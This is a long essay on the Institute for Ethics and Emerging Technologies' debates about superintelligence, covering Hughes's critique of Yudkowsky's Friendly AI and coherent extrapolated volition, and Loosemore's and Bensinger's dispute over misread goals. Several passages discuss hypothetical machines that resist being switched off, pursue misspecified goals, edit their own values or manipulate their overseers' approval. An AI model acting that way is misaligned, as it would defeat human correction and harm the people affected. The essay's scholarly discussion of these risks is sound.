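# Essays on AI risk, the Singularity and superintelligence from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

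## What is the IEET, and why did it take up catastrophic risk from AI?

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a small American think tank that studies how societies should handle powerful new technologies, from gene editing to artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded it in 2004. Over the next decade or so, its website and journal published many essays on machines more intelligent than people and whether they might end human history. Few other institutions discussed the subject at the time. Some writers thought the danger was real and wanted democratic governments to deal with it. Others thought the idea of such a machine was incoherent, and a few shared Bostrom's alarm.

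### Founders and outlook

Both founders came out of transhumanism, the movement that wants people to be free to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In 1998 Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), a membership body with local chapters and some 4,400 members, according to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*. Hughes had helped to lead it. The WTA, later renamed Humanity+, did the campaigning, and the IEET was to do the scholarly and policy work. The WTA also published *The Journal of Transhumanism*, which began in 1998, according to *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Blackford, 2014). The IEET took control of the journal in November 2004 and renamed it the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, according to JEET's *Journal History*. Bostrom and Hughes each edited it for a time.

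The institute calls its outlook "technoprogressive". IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* says that new technologies can free people, provided that democracies regulate them openly for safety and then make them available to everyone. The institute placed itself between two opponents, which IEET's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022) describes as a "bioconservative" coalition that wants to forbid human enhancement and technophiles who reject regulation. Most of this concerns drugs, genes and implants, but it also applies to catastrophic risk. If public regulation is what makes a technology good for people, then a technology that might kill everyone is an argument for more and better democratic government, rather than for giving the technology up or trusting its inventors.

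Fellows of the institute did not have to agree with any of this, and some did not call themselves transhumanists. The IEET's newsletter of October 2008 carried a range of views. In it, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, discusses a friend's claim that talk of an approaching Singularity is "bullshit". Michael Anissimov writes that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI or robotics make up the vast majority of the threat to humanity in the coming century. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, gives readers permission to slap the next forecaster who seriously says that something "changes everything".

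### The terms of the debate

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program is not a superintelligence, because it beats people only at chess. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*. The *Singularity*, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made popular in 1993, is a broader and vaguer idea. It is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. A Singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion, for instance if enhanced human brains brought it about slowly.

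An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a world tyranny that never ended would count even if everyone survived it.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence worked hardest on the machine side of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded it in 2000, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's term *Friendly AI* means a superintelligence designed so that its goals remain good for people even after it has repeatedly rewritten its own design. The rationalist community formed around his essays on how to reason well and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Many of its members came to regard AI as the gravest risk. They moved in the same small circles, in California and online, as the IEET's fellows, and Hughes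 became one of their critics.

Bostrom had set out the concept of existential risk in 2002, in a paper for the journal that the IEET would take over two years later. He ranked the ways humanity might end suddenly by his rough estimate of their probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and called this a subjective opinion.

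That paper largely explains why a think tank for human enhancement took up AI risk, because the think tank's co-founder and chairman was the man who had put the danger on the list. It also helps to explain why AI nearly always came up at the IEET's events as one entry in a list of catastrophes.

### "Securing the Future", 2006

In 2006 the IEET launched four programmes. Three dealt with the rights of the person, longer lives, and images of posthuman beings in fiction and popular culture. The fourth, "Securing the Future", was to identify threats to civilisation and press for global solutions.

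In April of that year George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist on the institute's board, had been talking with Hughes about what policies the IEET should adopt. Dvorsky (2006), in *Planning for disaster*, cited Bostrom on the danger of extinction and proposed that the institute support whatever would keep humanity going after a catastrophe: colonies in space and on Mars, gene banks, wildlife preserves off the planet, and perhaps biospheres deep underground. He worried that this was "too science-fictiony", and quoted *Dr. Strangelove* against himself. The proposal does not mention AI, and most of its remedies would not help much against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably also reach Mars.

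It is unclear how much of his list the programme took up. "Securing the Future" looks more like a heading for essays and events than a project with a staff and a budget. Such essays appeared on the website under a category that combined global democracy and security. One of them, Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny's *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, appeared in September 2008. It used the first test of the Large Hadron Collider, and the fear that the collider might create a black hole, as an occasion to discuss extinction in general.

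### The Mountain View seminar, 2008

In July 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford, and Oxford University Press published their book of the same name. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) shows that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute organized the conference. The last day covered superintelligent machines, according to the CNN story that IEET reproduced in *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008).

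The IEET's own event followed on 14 November 2008, at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The institute organised the one-day seminar, "Global Catastrophic Risks: Building a Resilient Civilization", with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with human survival. A place cost $100, or $150 at the door. The announcement, Lifeboat Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), urged participants to read the Oxford book first and listed Bostrom among the speakers. He does not appear in the programme in IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008), which the institute published two days after the event.

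Eleven people gave twelve talks. Anders Sandberg of Oxford opened with an overview and a caution about risk assessments. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, analysed the risk of nuclear deterrence failing. Others spoke about asteroids, nanotechnology, carbon and networks of tiny sensors, and Cascio spoke twice about resilience. None of the twelve titles mentions AI, which is surprising because two of the speakers were authorities on it. J. Storrs Hall had written *Beyond AI*, but he talked about controlling the weather with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had contributed two chapters to the Oxford book, one on AI and one on the biases that distort people's judgement of risk, and his talk in Mountain View was about the biases.

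Hughes (2008) mentioned AI in his talk, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*. He told the audience that it had a "strong libertarian bias" and saw the harm governments do but overlooked the harm from too little government. He said the United Nations' framework for disaster preparedness contained exactly what a meeting like theirs would recommend, but had no enforcement and hardly any money. He wanted the UN to have a standing army and a firmer source of funds, such as a tax on currency trades, and he wanted international licensing of equipment that can make pathogens. To illustrate the harm of too little government, he claimed that the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than life without a government affects the average Somali. That is hard to accept, given that famine under Stalin killed millions of ordinary people, but his case for international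 institutions does not depend on it.

Near the end, Hughes turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls for arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses, which he said already covered supercomputers and expert systems. He joked that if "Eliezer in his wisdom" built some kind of supercomputer, the world would have a right to ask him not to export it to North Korea. Hughes was treating advanced AI as a weapon, where the danger depends on who controls it, but Yudkowsky feared a machine that nobody would control, a risk that export controls don't address.

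### Dvorsky on catastrophe and democracy

Dvorsky's talk that afternoon is the best example of how the institute thought about risk politically. While most of the day's speakers asked how to prevent a catastrophe, he asked what the fear of one would do to free societies. He had announced the talk as "Democracy in danger" in *Goin' to California for a pair of conferences* (2008), and he turned it into an essay the month after he gave it.

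For decades, only a few states could obtain nuclear weapons. In *Future risks and the challenge to democracy*, Dvorsky (2008) expected the next weapons to be within reach of small groups of motivated people. He listed engineered pathogens, dirty bombs, nanotechnology, robotics and "misused artificial intelligence" among them. He argued that governments facing such threats would feel a need for unprecedented surveillance and obedience. Frightened leaders would distrust slow democratic remedies and turn to emergency powers, censorship and suspended elections. Repression would then give extremists new motives to use the weapons, which would seem to justify more repression. This cycle could end in a totalitarian state with tools that did not exist in the twentieth century, including total surveillance and the genetic or cybernetic redesign of its own citizens. Dvorsky counted such a state as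 an existential risk in itself, and it would be one under the definition above if it could make itself permanent.

He relied on history for evidence. In the transcript *Risks posed by political extremism* (2009), he described European fascism as a reaction to Bolshevism, and pointed to the Patriot Act and warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also warned against taking democracy for granted. According to figures in his essay, 38 per cent of the world's people lived in free countries in 1972, and only 46 per cent in 2008. He allowed for a better outcome through stronger transnational government, nuclear disarmament, or a "participatory panopticon", in which surveillance is open and accountable to citizens.

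In a comment on the essay, a reader named Paul Hughes objected that the public had accepted almost anything at first after 2001, but was now demanding the closure of Guantánamo and an end to secret rendition. This is a fair reply to the claim that one shock ruins a democracy. It is weaker against Dvorsky's forecast of repeated shocks, with no quiet years in between for the public to change its mind.

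AI has a small part in both the essay and the talk. The essay treats it as one weapon among several, and the talk also treats it as a cause of economic upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution. Neither describes a machine acting on goals of its own.

### Piedmont, 2014

"Global Existential Risks and Radical Futures" took place on 14 June 2014 in the veterans' hall at Piedmont, California, and this time the IEET was more a sponsor than an organiser. Hank Pellissier, an affiliate scholar and former managing director of the institute, produced it with two Russian activists, Alexey Turchin and Anya Petrova. The institute provided publicity and paid the keynote speaker's airfare, according to the announcement on LessWrong, *Global existential risks and radical futures conference June* (2014). The announcement describes 2000 to 2008 as a golden age of research on existential risk, after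 which new ideas stopped and nobody did anything to prevent the risks. It lists "No FAI theory exists" among the signs of failure, where FAI means Friendly AI.

Pellissier (2014), in *Global Catastrophic Risk conference*, called the event "Very Fun". Seth Baum, an IEET fellow who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave the keynote and ranked nuclear war as the most pressing threat. The novelist David Brin spoke over Skype about the virtues of democracy and progressives' failure to boast about their achievements. Pellissier asked for a future without poverty. He put "Unfriendly AI" first in his list of possible catastrophes, ahead of pandemics, grey goo, aliens and the breakdown of the simulation we might be living in, but he recorded no argument about it. Within weeks, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the subject a far larger audience.

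As far as the record shows, the three programmes produced lectures, transcripts, videos and essays such as Dvorsky's, but no policy paper on AI, draft treaty or funded research project. The institute gave people who worried about AI a platform and brought them together with people concerned with asteroids and the United Nations, but it did not research how to make an AI safe.

### The turn to work and enhancement

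The IEET's website still carried essays on catastrophe at the end of 2015, when *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) described how researchers increasingly studied such threats as a single field. From 2016, however, the IEET worked with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, and the partners settled on two programmes, one on AI and the future of work, democracy and conflict, and the other on human enhancement.

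The institute later settled on this course when it decided how to spend a bequest. In 2020 it began to receive roughly $1.1 million from the trust of the late Klaus Otten, on condition that it spend the money on the ethics and policy of AI and human enhancement. The IEET reported that about $434,000 had arrived by the end of 2022, and that small donations over the previous two years came to $800. The bequest would have allowed work on superintelligence, but the institute chose to fund a series of lectures and a two-year fellowship on the future of work, which went to the philosopher Alec Stubbs. Sandberg, who had opened the 2008 seminar by speaking about the end of civilisation, returned in 2022 to speak on the question "Why do we work?"

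The IEET has not entirely dropped its older concern with catastrophic risk. It still lists reducing such risks among its aims, and its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) still carries the motto "Working to Ensure that Humanity Survives and Thrives in the 21st Century". In June 2025, its Substack newsletter ran a piece titled "Democracy in Danger" about the entanglement of AI with fascism, which is closer to Dvorsky's worry than to Yudkowsky's.

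The institute published thousands of essays on its own website until 2019, then moved to the blogging platform Medium and later to Substack. The website's archive still has the old essays, some with readers' comments, and transcripts of the talks by Hughes and Dvorsky. The journal continues as the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which is peer-reviewed and has historically accepted about one in five papers. Much of the argument about superintelligence took place in short opinion pieces on the website, and the objections often came from readers.

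## Did the Singularity Institute's plan threaten democracy?

James Hughes thought the plan threatened democracy. The Singularity Institute wanted a small group of programmers to build the first superintelligence and give it goals that would be good for everyone. Hughes agreed that such a machine was coming and that it might be a disaster, but he objected to leaving the matter to the programmers. He argued against this mainly on practical grounds in a 2007 talk, and in a 2010 essay he made the stronger claim that the plan would amount to a dictatorship even if it worked.

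### The talk of 2007

Hughes spoke on 8 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the Singularity Institute's own conference, so he was criticising his hosts. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward*, Hughes (2007) called it very likely that self-willed machines more intelligent than people would exist within fifty years. He thought them dangerous because they might magnify the malice and stupidity of the people who controlled them, or develop aims of their own that conflicted with ours. He admitted that he had believed in such machines since he was about twelve, and not for entirely rational reasons. He later justified the belief with a sociological argument that organisations have memories and intentions, divide and reproduce, and are already a kind of greater-than-human intelligence, even if only at the level of a "squalling baby".

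He called Friendly AI a good project but gave several reasons to doubt it. The first was that in ten years of feeding and handling his family's gecko, he had never felt that he communicated with it, although by his figure people share 60 per cent of their DNA with geckos. A machine mind might be at least as remote from us, and might run so fast that people seemed like statues to it. It might look for someone to talk to and choose the New York Stock Exchange, or the bacteria in our gut. The gecko is a good example to give anyone who expects a machine to be kind because it is clever. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky (2004), who also warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a machine would lack the emotional psychology people share, and thought this was why somebody had to work on Friendly AI.

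Hughes also thought that a machine's motives could drift, or that the machine could edit them. He showed a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill its guests, and then slips away to change the entry. Yudkowsky had an answer to this, which Hughes did not discuss. A machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve a fixed goal will not let anyone tamper with that goal, because it would then serve the old one badly. If so, drift is unlikely in a machine of this design, but a goal that was wrong from the start would be very hard to correct. (Richard Loosemore, another IEET writer, later denied that a superintelligence would hold goals in this rigid way.)

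His last complaint was that the hope resembled religious *millennialism*, the belief that the present world is about to give way to a perfect one. Hughes said he had a utopian side and an apocalyptic side himself and found both useful, but he worried about the bias they produce. Singularitarians, who expected the Singularity and wanted to hurry it along, would admit under pressure that it might end in catastrophe. In Hughes's account, they still wanted to go full speed ahead because the machine would be Friendly and would come out of its box like Christ with a host of angels. On whether it was equally religious to fear nuclear war, Hughes said that it depended on what the frightened person did. He considered working for arms control serious engagement, but called it magical thinking to rely on "three guys in their shorts" in a computer laboratory.

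This description of Yudkowsky is about half right. He was not an optimist. He wrote in a 2004 paper that the Earth is "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", because a careless programmer might train a machine to make people smile and end up with a machine that fills the solar system with miniature smiles. But he did believe that only his own institute had even tried to plan for the programmers choosing the wrong morality, which is close to what Hughes described. The resemblance to a religion is a reason to check the Singularitarians' reasoning for wishful thinking, but it cannot show that the reasoning is wrong.

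### Five proposals

Hughes made five proposals of his own. He wanted designers to make empathy for people one of the aims of AI research, which is hard to reconcile with the point about the gecko. He also conceded that machine minds would probably evolve beyond human emotions anyway.

Hughes spent longer on defences against self-willed software, whether somebody released it or it evolved on the internet. He cited that week's news about the Storm Worm, malicious software that had taken over up to two million computers. When a researcher repeatedly tried to download it for study, the infected machines attacked the researcher. Hughes did not claim that the worm was intelligent, but he thought software only as clever as a cockroach would be bad enough. He wanted governments and security firms to build detectors and countermeasures on top of the networks that already tracked computer viruses.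 However, he thought the police would probably need AI of their own, and might have as little control over it as a soldier has over an elephant on a battlefield.

Hughes also argued that people should enhance their intelligence to compete with machines. Industrial countries would need a *social wage*, an income for everyone funded by what robots produce, because automation would remove the need for most human occupations by mid-century. He quoted one forecast of 50 per cent unemployment by 2050 and another of 60 per cent by 2030, and called the second "way too optimistic".

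Hughes's remaining proposal combined rights with licences. He said a machine mind that could understand and obey the duties of a citizen should be able to own property and vote. But any mind, human or artificial, would need a licence to use abilities as dangerous as a car, and accountable democratic governments should control the AI equivalents of bombs. Perhaps only governments should own a superintelligence above a certain level, he said, and perhaps some technology should be illegal. This was his furthest departure from the Singularity Institute, and he left it to the last moments of the talk. He did not say how voters would hold a government accountable if it owned the only superintelligence, which would be a far greater advantage than owning the only nuclear weapons.

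### The singleton and coherent extrapolated volition

Hughes's 2010 essay discusses two ideas that he thought could justify rule without consent. One is Bostrom's *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom wanted one because rival states may be unable to stop an arms race that none of them wants, and may engineer their workers to keep up with one another until humanity has turned into something it regrets. A single authority could forbid both. Bostrom expressly allowed for this authority to be a democratic world government rather than a machine.

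*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) was Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. He explains *volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. More time to think can also change what someone wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a family but no longer wants it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

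The machine would try to do this for all of humanity. It would model people in as much detail as it needed and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would also track how far to trust each estimate, since a wish might be unpredictable, self-contradictory, or so far from a person's present views that they would find it incomprehensible.

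The machine would then compare the results, acting on people's extrapolated wishes where they agreed strongly and leaving the choice open where they diverged. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. Within two days Yudkowsky had stopped regarding these weightings as essential, but he left them in the paper. The extrapolated wishes could also change the procedure itself, perhaps by replacing it with a legislature or a constitution, or by shutting it down.

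### Enlightened despotism

Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, placed this proposal in the history of the Enlightenment, which he thought had left two political traditions. The liberal tradition, best stated by John Stuart Mill, holds that free people generally know their own interests better than anyone else does, while the other holds that a rational ruler knows them better. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than 200 rats of his own species, and Frederick II of Prussia and Joseph II of Austria reformed their countries from above. Hughes believed that transhumanists had inherited both traditions. When the World Transhumanist Association asked its members in 2005 and 2007 whether multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing system, a third of respondents did not say it was.

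Hughes put Yudkowsky among the heirs of the despots. He read Yudkowsky as thinking that human reasoning is so biased that people should stop governing themselves by debate and hand their affairs to a machine programmed to act in their interests. Hughes compared this with the Leninist party, which claimed to express what the workers really wanted. Marxists call the workers' failure to see this themselves *false consciousness*. CEV puts everyone in the workers' position, because it treats the machine's conclusions about what a person wants as that person's true wishes.

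In January 2010, he admitted that he too would be tempted by enlightened despotism if he could convince himself it was the only way forward. He pointed to the failure of health care reform in the United States (Congress passed the bill two months later) and the collapse of climate talks.

### Does the comparison hold?

Hughes cut short his most damaging evidence, a quotation from Yudkowsky. A reader had asked Yudkowsky what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV. In Hughes's version, Yudkowsky answers only that arguing with your own extrapolated volition is silly, dangerous and harmful. Hughes quotes the words accurately but omits the next paragraph, where Yudkowsky imagines disagreeing with the CEV himself. Yudkowsky writes that his own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's, or the extrapolation might simply be wrong. He says a CEV "has no moral authority" and he would be under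 no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Hughes made a similar cut when he quoted Yudkowsky's claim, in a 2008 chapter on AI, that raising a hundred million dollars is vastly easier than changing global politics. In the same sentence, Yudkowsky concedes that global political change is "not impossible to push through".

Yudkowsky's full answer does not entirely meet the criticism, however. A few lines later, he guesses that a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, and he asks for one that will "shut up and help". Dissenters would be free to disagree, but they could not examine its reasons and would have nobody to persuade.

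Much of the rest of the paper answers Hughes's criticism in advance. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because people are too bad at guessing another person's volition and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He refused to write a bill of rights into the machine because he thought choosing the rights would amount to taking over the world. He described CEV as emergency first aid for humanity and expected it to give way to direct voting. None of this sounds like Lenin, because Lenin's party had a doctrine about what the workers needed and Yudkowsky deliberately avoided one.

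But people would vote directly only once they were "grown enough to handle it", and the machine would use its model of them to determine when that was. Defenders of colonial rule promised self-government on the same terms, and Hughes's essay mentions their idea of a "period of tutelage". The plan also lacks firm protection for minorities. When the reader Christian Rovner worried that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might disenfranchise the other 20, Yudkowsky agreed that he had not ruled it out. Nobody outside the project would vote on whether to start. The programmers could abandon the work, or they could appoint a "Last Judge", a single broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

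Hughes quotes two responses from 2007 to the fear of a machine ruler, both by people sympathetic to Yudkowsky. Michael Anissimov wrote that power corrupts people for evolutionary reasons, since our ancestors benefited from rewarding allies and punishing enemies once they had power. An AI designed without selfish motives could be immune. Kaj Sotala stressed that the AI would direct humanity gradually towards what everyone would want, and would not upgrade it in an instant. Hughes took Anissimov to mean that the machine would be completely trustworthy, which is more than Anissimov wrote. Corruption is also only one of the ways in which rulers go wrong. The machine that fills the solar system with smiley faces does so because it has the wrong goal, not because it is corrupt. Elections and courts exist partly to deal with rulers who are sincerely mistaken, and neither unselfish motives nor a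 gradual pace would do that.

So Hughes was right about how the machine would come to power and about the position of anyone who objected to it later, but wrong, or at least unfair, about whose wishes it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky would probably have accepted part of this and thought it beside the point. He believed that somebody would build a superintelligence, that the first one might determine everything that followed, and that his plan was better than being dead. Hughes never really answered that argument. In the 2007 talk he imagined Singularitarians telling him that an AI would make itself a god in 3.5 seconds. He replied "Well, okay, maybe", and said that people would then have to discuss how to prevent it. His case is much stronger than Yudkowsky's if machines improve slowly enough for parliaments to act, but if they improve overnight there may be no democratic option left to defend.

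Bostrom's democratic singleton resembles the strong world institutions that Hughes wanted, but it may not protect democracy. A singleton can by definition defeat every internal threat to its supremacy, so a world government with that power would need a very good reason to leave office after losing an election.

### The same charge against Hughes

In February 2009, a year before the essay, the rhetorician Dale Carrico argued on his blog Amor Mundi that Hughes's own movement, transhumanism, was part of the problem. Carrico had defended a basic income beside Hughes on a conference panel in 2005. Hughes had described the Singularitarians as a subculture within transhumanism, and a guaranteed income as a cause that many on its left supported. Carrico thought that hardly any transhumanists wanted a basic income and that an overwhelming majority believed in some form of the Singularity. He called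 the movement a "Robot Cult", a barely concealed religion whose faith in technology led to uncritical and authoritarian politics. He thought that Hughes, by welcoming anyone who favoured technology, whatever their politics, was helping people whose aims he would hate.

Carrico gave no figures for either headcount. The surveys that Hughes cited a year later give Carrico some support, though they also show that two thirds of the members endorsed liberal democracy. Carrico also accused Hughes of wanting to impose his own idea of the best kind of human being in the name of health care. This accusation has some basis. In the 2007 talk, Hughes had suggested that "maybe we could purify the humans" by finding and treating the roots of sociopathy and violent tendencies, and he did not say who would choose the tendencies or whether anyone could refuse. He was more careful in the later essay, where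 he insisted that state projects for human betterment should not lightly override people's control of their own minds and bodies. Carrico sided with Hughes on the regulation of AI. When a commenter on the blog saw a budding left-wing authoritarianism in Hughes's eagerness to police machines, Carrico replied that regulation by legitimate and accountable authorities is not authoritarian.

Torres (2023) made a much better-known version of the accusation in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which discusses the label TESCREAL, also used by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The label treats seven movements as one ideology, including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). Hughes was now accused alongside the people he had criticised. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher later at Vanderbilt University,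 replied the same year with the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and they were still arguing against the acronym on the Bungacast podcast in *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

The 2010 essay is fairly good evidence for Hughes's side, since he could hardly have quarrelled with Yudkowsky over democracy if they had shared one ideology. But the overlap in people is real, as Bostrom's career shows. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned the religious charge back on the critics by tracing their talk of millenarianism to Christian theology and to ideological disputes of the early and mid twentieth century. The same argument presumably applies to Hughes's jokes about the rapture, but an accusation can be true even if it has religious origins.

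### What the IEET wanted in 2026

The social wage has lasted best of the five proposals of 2007. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which Hughes wrote after the American election of November 2024, calls for a small but growing universal basic income and for labour rights that give workers more say over the automation of their jobs. Hughes argues that language models rest on the collective labour of billions of people, who therefore deserve a say in how the models work and a share of the profits. He wants experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models, or with treating them as public utilities.

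The institute still took this position in 2026. Its May Day newsletter (IEET, 2026) described a talk in which Hughes proposed treating AI as a public utility, guaranteeing everyone a share of computing power ("universal basic compute"), and using redistribution to stop the rich from capturing the technology. The newsletter also recommended an essay urging the left to democratise AI instead of fighting data centre construction.

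In 2007 Hughes wanted governments to control the strongest AI because it was as dangerous as a bomb. A public utility, by contrast, is meant to ensure that everyone has access. A government cannot easily restrict a dangerous ability and also guarantee it to everyone, and the agenda does not explain how to reconcile these aims. It names AI risk, along with nuclear and biological weapons, as a reason for stronger transnational institutions, but its policies do not cover detecting self-willed software or designing machines for empathy. Catastrophe received more attention at the conference that the IEET held with London Futurists in September 2026. The programme in London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* includes a talk on a future international AI agency and another by a campaigner from PauseAI UK.

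By then public ownership was no longer a fringe idea. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to take a compulsory 50 per cent stake in AI companies for the public, while OpenAI proposed a fund of donated shares that some in the industry put at 1 to 5 per cent. Sanders pointed out in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Office of Senator Sanders) that Anthropic had suggested national wealth funds too. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that owning shares ties the public interest to the companies' profits and valuations. That is a problem for any scheme that pays citizens out of AI stock, including the dividends Hughes wants, but less of one for a public utility, which could serve its users without having to raise a share price.

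In a talk covered in the May Day newsletter, Hughes embraced government by algorithm as "more fixable than biased human institutions", even though in 2010 he had criticised Yudkowsky for a very similar preference, for machine minds with "understandable code" over human brains full of bias. For Hughes, the difference is that people would have to govern the algorithms, and he regards governing them as a matter of political power.

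## Would a superintelligent machine misread its goals or stop improving itself?

Hughes assumed that a superintelligence could have aims that conflict with ours. Two other IEET writers raised technical doubts about the machines people feared. In 2012 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not pursue a goal in an obviously mistaken way. The same year, David Eubanks argued that a machine able to redesign itself would eventually make itself feel successful instead of achieving its goals, because that is easier, and would then decline.

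### The dopamine drip

Loosemore was attacking a story that had become common by then. In it, programmers build an immensely capable machine and tell it to make people happy. The machine concludes that the surest method is to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. People protest and the programmers explain that they didn't mean this, but the machine goes ahead and nobody can stop it. The psychologist Gary Marcus had described the drip in *The New Yorker*, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* had a version in which the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars".

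Loosemore first replied in a short IEET essay, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", and gave the fuller argument two years later in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). He thought the story needed a machine that was brilliant enough to defeat every attempt to switch it off, yet believed that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. He wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed the drip, and he could not see why the same proposal should count as superintelligent when it came from a computer.

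Loosemore traced the problem to an assumption he named the *doctrine of logical infallibility*. A machine that follows the doctrine can hold uncertain beliefs and update them, but once it reaches a conclusion, it never considers that its reasoning may have gone wrong. Any superintelligence would know how easily that happens. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries and its probabilities contain errors. It also has to stop long searches before they finish, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. When everyone on Earth objects to a plan for making them happy, that is strong evidence of a mistake. A machine that ignores this evidence knows it is fallible but acts as if it were not, which is why Loosemore called it incoherent.

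His second argument is better. It appears briefly in the 2012 essay and again in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer text he posted on LessWrong in 2015. If the machine can dismiss overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has presumably always done the same with evidence about physics, engineering and people, so it would never have become superintelligent. This argument needs only the plausible idea that bad reasoning is rarely confined to one subject, not a contradiction in the machine's logic.

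### Many weak constraints

Loosemore blamed the story on an old idea of how to build a mind, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". In such a machine, each symbol stands for something identifiable in the world, and the machine combines symbols into statements with degrees of truth. A separate component holds the goals, also as statements. It scores every possible state of the world and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. If someone writes a goal badly, nothing else in the machine corrects the error.

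His alternative was *swarm relaxation*, in which huge numbers of elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many as possible of the constraints that link them. A single element need not stand for anything, and each constraint is weak enough for the others to override it. Such a machine would presumably represent happiness through many associations rather than a definition, linking it to pleasure but also to choice, company, consent and what people say about how they feel. The drip fits the association with pleasure but conflicts with nearly all the others, so the machine would abandon the plan long before anyone had to protest.

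Loosemore pointed out that nobody had ever built a logical AI with anything like human abilities, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already existed in the form of people. This helps his case less than he thought, because people are also the best evidence that a mind can understand what others want and ignore it, as successful swindlers usually understand their victims very well.

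Loosemore also made the much bolder claim that even a machine built on the rigid plan would notice the contradiction in its own design and convert itself to swarm relaxation. He wrote that it would also give a secure place to "checking code", which compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such code an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might simply rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine would do that before asking whether it was allowed to. That is a fair answer if the check covers every action, including the rewiring. But somebody still has to tell the machine what counts as asking, and a sufficiently persuasive machine could word the question to get a yes to almost anything.

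### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong in 2013 that the genie knows what you meant, but doesn't care. A superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they do. But its understanding is part of its picture of the world, and its goals are a separate matter. (Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal says much the same.)

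In Bensinger's argument, programmers have to write the goal into an early machine, the "seed", before it is clever enough to understand them. By the time the seed has improved itself enough to grasp what human beings value, it is already pursuing whatever the programmers wrote, and its new knowledge gives it no reason to pursue something else. Adding an instruction to become friendly as soon as it knows what friendliness is would not help, because the programmers have to write that instruction in code too and can get it wrong in the same way. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discussed the proposal to make the machine want what we want before it escapes our control, and warned that human values are too complex to specify easily.

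Bensinger's distinction also gives an answer to Loosemore's better argument. If a machine has false beliefs about physics, its plans fail, which gives it a reason to correct those beliefs. But its plans may work very well even if its goal isn't the one its makers intended, so it can learn to reason well about everything without correcting the goal.

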